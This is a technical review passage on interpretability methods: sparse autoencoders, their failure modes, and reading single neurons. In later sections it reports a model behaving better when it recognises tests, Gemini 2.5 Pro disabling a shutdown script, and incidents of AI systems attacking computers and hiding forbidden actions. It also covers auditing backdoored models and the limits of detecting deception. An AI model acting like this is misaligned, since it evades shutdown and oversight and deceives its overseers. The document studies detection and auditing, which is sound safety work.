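Templeton and colleagues found that rare concepts often had no feature of their own. The loss function can explain this. If a concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, with strength $a$ when present, leaving it out adds about $p\,a^2$ to the average squared error. Leaving out a concept that occurs once in a million tokens therefore adds a thousandth as much error as leaving out an equally strong one that occurs once in a thousand. When the number of features is limited, training will cover the more common concept first.

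Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two remedies that improve access to rare concepts. One is to train the SAE on text from a specialised field, where the concept is less rare. The other, called tilted risk, gives more weight to the activations that the SAE reconstructs worst. In place of the average loss, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{t} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tL}\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss on one activation and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. With $t = 1$, an activation with a loss of 3 influences training $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as one with a loss of 1. Specialised text is easy to choose for chemistry or law. It is harder to choose for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

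### Splitting and absorption

A concept can also lose its feature because the dictionary has room for more specific ones. Suppose "French text" and "legal text" have perpendicular directions of length one, and a French contract activates both at strength 1. Two features rebuild this activation with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "French legal text" feature pointing halfway between them needs a value of 1.41, so its penalty is $1.41\lambda$. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors the combined feature, because it takes up one of the $K$ places instead of two.

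A large dictionary may have features for French contracts, French recipes and French poetry but none for French in general, an effect called splitting. Someone who monitors only the contract feature will miss the recipes, but someone who finds all the separate features can add up their values to recover the general concept.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists and seems to work. Take a feature for words that start with S. Let $s$ be its direction and $w$ the direction for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length one. Leaving out everything else, the activation is $s$ on "snake", which has no feature of its own, and $s + w$ on "short". Two dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

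| Dictionary | Word | "Starts with S" | "Short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | snake | 1 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| Separate features | short | 1 | 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| With absorption | snake | 1 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| With absorption | short | 0 | 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

In the second dictionary, the direction of the "short" feature is $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$, so it also encodes that the word starts with S. The encoder has to keep the general feature inactive on "short", which it can do by scoring activations with $s - w$. The score is 1 on "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Training leads to this dictionary because its penalty is lower.

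The label "starts with S" would still do well on the usual detection test, since few of the randomly chosen inactive examples would be the word "short". A probe along $s$ does not miss "short", since it scores 1 on both words. Chanin and colleagues, who named this fault absorption, used probes to find words on which a first-letter feature should have been active but wasn't. Their results suggested that changing the size or sparsity of a dictionary is not enough to prevent absorption.

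Nested dictionaries, described earlier, reduce the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues also mention parent–child gates, which let a specific feature activate only when a more general one is active.

### Different runs, different features

If different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, two training runs may well produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting points, and found that the runs shared about 30% of their features. The usual test counts a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some direction in the other dictionary is at least 0.7. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which used smaller dictionaries, found sharing rates between 44% and 68%.

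Features that two dictionaries share can still behave differently. In the example above, the "starts with S" feature has the same direction in both dictionaries, and the two "short" features have a similarity of 0.71, so both pairs would count as shared. But only one of the two "starts with S" features is active on "short".

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of parts that cannot be divided further. Adding some features from a larger SAE improved a smaller one, which showed that the smaller one was incomplete. Features in the larger SAE could often be divided. A second SAE, trained on the first one's feature directions, split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

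Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs largely agree on the subspaces that groups of features span, even when the individual features differ, so the dictionaries aren't arbitrary. The same is true of the S example, where either pair of features spans the plane that contains $s$ and $w$. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Researchers can therefore train several SAEs and rely more on the features that recur, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a recurring feature can still have a wrong description.

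### Concepts on curves

Some concepts may not have a single direction at all. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with neighbouring days 51 degrees apart. Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in real language models, for days and for months. A direction that points at Wednesday gives these scores:

| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 0.62 |
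| Monday, Friday | −0.22 |
| Sunday, Saturday | −0.90 |

No threshold on this score can separate Tuesday from Thursday. An SAE can still rebuild every point with seven easily labeled features, one for each day. The angles between these features' directions preserve the circle of days, but the labels don't show it. The model can find the day three days later by rotating any point three-sevenths of the way around the circle. In terms of the seven features, this single operation becomes seven separate facts, such as "Monday leads to Thursday".

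Researchers at Anthropic also found geometric structure behind a counting task (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, October 2025). Some newer methods look for subspaces or manifolds (curves, surfaces and similar shapes in a higher-dimensional space) instead of single directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the value of any such method depends on whether the shapes it finds capture the distinction a researcher wants to study.

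### One direction that dominates the scores

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports that massive activations distort the measurements researchers use to judge SAEs. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, at a few token positions. Early MLP layers write them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract heavy attention whatever the text is about. Because these values are so large, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

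An SAE that rebuilds this direction well gets a high score even if it does badly on everything else. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction, then

$$\text{total missed} = w_1 \times \text{missed along it} + (1 - w_1) \times \text{missed elsewhere}$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies elsewhere. The SAE missed 33% of that, but this is just 0.04% of the total variance, so its reported score was 99.96%.

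The dominant direction also makes some features look far more important than they are. Suppose the activation is (100, 0) and the first number is the dominant direction. One feature along (1, 0) could reconstruct it exactly, but so could two features along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 100, because their second numbers cancel. Removing the first of these two leaves (50, −87), which has a large second number where the original had zero. The model's predictions then get much worse, so the removed feature seems very important.

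In thousands of dimensions there are infinitely many such combinations, and each training run produces a different one. Of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage in GPT-2, about 47 had no match in a second run, whereas only about 27 would be expected among 50 features picked at random. Separate tests confirmed that most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation, not from losing the dominant direction. Researchers often choose features for circuits from the top of such rankings, so they may be selecting features that another training run would not reproduce.

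The choice of sparsity rule matters a lot here. The table shows the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run:

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 95% |

The L1 penalty helps because the two cancelling features have values that add up to 200, while the single aligned feature needs only 100. Newer designs dropped this penalty to avoid shrinkage, but that also removed the protection against cancelling features. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%.

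Another repair is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of important features that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5%, and substituting the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions by up to 44% less. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The share of all dictionary features that recurred hardly rose, so this fault explains why the top-ranked features are unstable, but not why dictionaries differ in general.

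It also affects some models much more than others. AxBench and the comparison on 113 detection tasks both used Gemma 2 models, where the important features mostly recur anyway. Llama 3.1 8B has its massive activations mainly at the first token, so leaving out that token solves most of the problem in Llama but not in Qwen.

### Why an inactive feature proves little

These faults do limited harm to researchers who use features to look for ideas, because they can check an active feature's label by reading the text and steering with the feature. An inactive feature gives them nothing to check. The concept may be in the reconstruction error, have no feature, be split among features that nobody is monitoring, or have been absorbed by a more specific feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

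Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a "deception" feature is active on 60 of the deceptive answers and 9 of the 900 honest ones. Before checking the feature, an auditor would give any answer a 10% chance of being deceptive. If the feature is active, that chance rises to 87% (60 of 69), which is strong evidence of deception. If the feature is inactive, the chance only falls to 4.3% (40 of 931), which is weak evidence of honesty.

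In practice the auditor wouldn't know that the feature misses 40% of cases. A probe can miss deception too, but the labelled examples needed to train it can also be used to estimate how often it fails, at least on similar deception. Olah hoped to show that a model will never lie, which would require a complete list of features, each active whenever it should be.

### Guarantees and independent evidence

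In 2025, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability alone cannot be relied on to detect deception. In an interview that September, quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". In Nanda's view, models are too messy for people ever to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised this position as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

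Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles, only one of which is specific to dictionaries. This is that superposition may extend across layers. The others apply more widely. Models now work over many steps, with random choices and external tools, which makes the computation far more complicated than a single pass through the network. Also, when researchers switch off one component, others compensate, so the results of these experiments are hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues picture a network as having some clear structure behind its main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Most successes so far concern the clear structure. If a model's deception depended on the long tail, an auditor could understand the main structure correctly and still miss the deception.

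Amodei was more hopeful, writing in the spring of 2025 that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

The best case for imperfect tools is that they can catch failures that other tools miss. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts misses 20% of deceptive answers and a tool that reads activations misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the answers, so even a poor second tool halves the number of failures. If the second tool misses everything the first one misses, it adds nothing. Nanda and colleagues accept this argument and count "decorrelated evidence" among the advantages of interpretability. The dispute is more about how much confidence partial tools can justify than about whether they are useful.

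We need experiments to tell how independent different tools' mistakes are. Reading activations plausibly helps when they contain information that the model doesn't write down, as when Opus 4.5 interpreted invented search results as an attack. But an oracle that reconstructs the text from the activations may make the same mistakes as a transcript monitor. Two tools that read the same activations may also miss the same things.

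### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research in March 2025. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, each project should aim at a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and test its progress on a measurable task that stands in for that problem.

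The team changed its approach partly because models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests. Most interpretability methods struggled with that behaviour because it involved large models, long reasoning and complex environments. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own work. It thought the strongest argument for the new approach was that it seemed likely to have more impact.

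The team used SAEs as its main example of how research can go wrong without a task to measure progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them largely by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from trying SAEs on tasks, such as training probes on their features, which gave disappointing results. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover unexpected things, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

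Nanda and colleagues modelled the new approach on work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover, but they doubt that this happened.

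Sometimes even steering is unnecessary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. After they specified in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

In comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that looking for a path to impact in advance steers people away from the curiosity that produces major scientific discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious work to stop, but they regard it as one bet among several and think it should be judged, like the others, by its results on tasks.

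Anthropic announced its own change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

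One reason Lindsey gives is that people may become less able to monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to serious incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

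Anthropic's reasons for its change concern a growing need for interpretability, so the change is not in itself evidence that feature dictionaries failed. DeepMind's change is partly such evidence, because its team cited disappointing results with SAEs among its reasons. Anthropic has also developed methods that need no dictionary, including one that trains Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

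## Whether neurons can be read without extraction

Researchers turned to feature extraction because single neurons seemed unreadable, a view based on the low neuron scores of 2023 and the superposition hypothesis. In 2026 several groups reported that neurons in current models are much easier to interpret than those scores suggested. If they are right, researchers could avoid many of the faults of dictionaries by interpreting neurons directly. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change between dictionary training runs, and keeping all of them leaves no reconstruction error.

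### What a neuron adds

Bills and colleagues described neurons by the text that activates them. The newer studies also look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This contribution is always a multiple of one fixed vector, the neuron's column in the MLP's last matrix, so only its size and sign change from token to token.

The sign matters because many recent models use gated MLPs. In these, a neuron computes two dot products with its input, a gate score $g$ and a second score $u$, and combines them:

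$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds $5.7w$. If $g$ is −3 and $u$ is still 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −2, the neuron adds $-5.7w$, which has the opposite effect on the output. A neuron can therefore have two different functions, one for each sign of its activation, and researchers now often describe these two "poles" separately.

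*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", although the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it activates doesn't include that name. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so someone who read the vector $w$ without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

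Describing the neuron's output is enough for a researcher who wants to know why the model said "John". It helps less with monitoring, because a password-cracking alarm that relied on this neuron would also go off in conversations about the Bible.

The newer studies also focus on strong activations. Bricken and colleagues avoided this because it can hide polysemanticity. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model can work without them.

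*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

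### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles mainly do one job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

These shares depend on what counts as a single function and how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it checked only the text before each token.

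Cammarata explains most such mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect, during training, things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

The best evidence for this view comes from image models. Elhage and colleagues had treated the hard-to-interpret late layers of InceptionV1 as evidence for superposition. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the main reason the original layer was hard to read. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised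 in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The 90% figure for language models is less certain. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a reader looking for a connection between two things can almost always find one. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even along random directions in BERT.

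Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more formally. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, so even a vague description can score well.

Their simulation test is more convincing. They switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then supplied activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. If the description had been much too broad, the model would have guessed activations in the wrong places. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

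Most neurons in this study had either a single "mode" (a group of related functions) or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron was mainly about Colorado, with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A neuron's output could also be a mixture if $w$ promoted several unrelated words. Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

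The 1% and the 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron passes the output test even though two unrelated topics activate it, so a low rate of mixed outputs doesn't mean that 99% of neurons each respond to only one kind of text.

Neurons in small models may also be more likely to respond to unrelated kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The automatic description of the second neuron still scored 0.93. *DUNE* splits each such neuron into about 20 subunits that respond to narrower patterns, such as cell biology or sports scores.

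### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues needed many more neurons than features to explain how a small model handles subject-verb agreement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and found that neurons could do as well as SAE features.

They used 300 pairs of inputs per task, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to find circuits, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. If a circuit is good, the model still prefers the right verb when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value, and loses that preference when the circuit itself is set to its average value.

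One of the two changes that closed the gap was to measure neurons by their activations before the MLP's last matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Some earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", but those entries have no special meaning because the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together.

The team also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that needs only one backward pass. RelP treats attention weights and some other quantities as fixed, much as attribution graphs do, and splits credit equally between two numbers that are multiplied together. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons met both conditions almost perfectly. RelP only slightly improved the results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

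Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and so on. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, produced the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, editing a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

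This is good evidence that the model computes "Texas" on the way to "Austin", and getting it did not require training a transcoder. It is weaker evidence that a person could have discovered the circuit from neurons alone, because the team already knew which groups to look for. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded which neurons contributed most to each prediction, and grouped neurons that were important together more often than expected by chance. They then tested the groups on new prompts.

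One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Across 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", removing the six changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average, from an average starting value of 0.57. When Shilov and colleagues kept only those six and another four that are nearly always important, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, the probability changed by only 0.08.

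Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, because the others make up for it. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

The search also found thousands of other groups, for tasks such as closing brackets, copying a file name from earlier in the text and multiplying. But even together, the groups explain little of what the model does. A group of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on only 3.3%. Some of the remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, and the search may also have missed some groups.

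### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are good units, a transcoder trained to imitate an MLP layer might rediscover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that this often happens in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

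In the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 37.1% of the dictionary but 82.8% of all feature activations, because they are active far more often than other features. In the 1B model the shares were 5.9% and 57.9%. Neuron features were much less common in early layers.

Neuron features also help explain why two training runs find different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. Between 48% and 78% of the features that recurred across a pair were neuron features, depending on dictionary size. The largest dictionary had a million features, but only about 22,000 of them recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

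In the same layer, they compared derivatives, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3 against the real MLP, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. So the other features help reproduce the layer's output but don't respond to changes as the layer does. This is a serious problem for attribution graphs, which are meant to show how one part of a computation affects the next.

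The way people train transcoders may partly explain the pattern. With the TopK rule, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions, so longer or better training might have made them more stable. With JumpReLU, most of the features still in use moved far from where they started, and a substantial number that were not neuron features recurred between runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not work out what those features represent.

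### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran the 113 detection tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test SAEs. Probes on a few strongly active neurons did at least as well as probes on transcoder features for all eight transcoders they tried. This is an easy standard to meet, since ordinary probes on the activations had matched or beaten SAE features on those tasks.

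*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) made the more useful comparison with trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readouts, without labelled examples or training.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is therefore still the better choice for a developer who can collect labels. Neurons seem more useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has labelled examples of it yet.

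Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. SAE features had not matched the trained methods in AxBench. But prompting had outperformed the trained methods there, so matching them doesn't make neurons the best way to control a model.

The clearest advantage of neurons may be in auditing. Finetuning changes a model's weights but leaves each neuron in its place, so an auditor can compare every neuron with the same one in the original model. A crosscoder must first learn a shared dictionary. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits acquired through subliminal learning (training on another model's seemingly unrelated outputs). They found neurons responsible for the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find those behaviours from the weights. Finetuning had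 largely reused functions that the neurons already had.

They also studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

All of these models were open-weight, and researchers had planted the hidden behaviours, which probably made them easier to find.

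### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues found that one model can lose 92.2% of its expert-neuron activations. inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

In all four families of dense models (ordinary ones without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

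| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Readable neurons would not by themselves make a whole model understandable, because nobody can read 286,000 of them to understand one token. The study did not test whether most neurons have one job, so it doesn't refute that claim, which inneratom-ai plans to test next. The result is also consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons, since those explain one choice between two verb forms, while the loss depends on everything the model predicts.

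The 92.2% figure also looks less impressive because it excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough.

Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, these neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. The model Goodfire tested may be different, since its router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling.

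An average over ordinary text can also hide rare failures. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the Goodfire results depend on the prompts tested, whereas people want interpretability largely because models can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.0, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, their loss would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about a 330th of its former probability. The weak activations would then be crucial in the unusual cases that an auditor cares about.

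Other researchers doubted Cammarata's essay as soon as it appeared. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

Potts's criticism was fair in October, but the November studies added measurements that the essay lacked. Hilton's is harder to answer, because every neuron in a model could be readable and people could still understand very little of how the neurons work together. Neel Nanda and colleagues made a related point ten months before the essay in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describing networks as having a long tail of messy rules behind their clear structure. Studies of strong activations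 are likely to find the clear structure first.

### What extraction would still offer

If the neuron results hold up, SAEs and transcoders will no longer be the default way to study MLP layers, and new ones will have to outperform a good neuron baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that this baseline treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and keep about 64 of the strongest activations. Earlier comparisons that skipped these steps may have made SAEs and transcoders look better than they were.

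Extraction would still have uses within MLP layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases and picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The chosen feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the chosen neuron in almost none. The neurons still detected the phrases very well by the usual measure, AUC, averaging 0.988, so a high detection score doesn't show that a neuron stands for the phrase.

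Features were also easier to interpret than neurons when the examples included weaker activations. In one task, translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each respond to several things. The transcoder combined neurons into features that responded only to red. This looks like the untangling that extraction was supposed to do, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

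Neurons exist only in MLP layers. The residual stream and the attention heads have no equivalent units, so researchers still need an SAE, a probe or a lens to find out what a residual stream vector contains or why a head attended to a particular word. For this reason, Kamath and colleagues used SAE features to explain attention.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder with neuron directions instead of random ones, the transcoder reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead features. The share of its features that aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) separates the concepts within a neuron using only the model's weights.

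Developers could instead train models whose neurons are easier to read. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. Descriptions of its neurons scored 0.866 on a detection test, 43% higher than those for an ordinary model with the same loss. Bricken and colleagues had abandoned this approach because such neurons could remain polysemantic. The new result suggests that it can still help considerably, but developers would have to change how they build their models.
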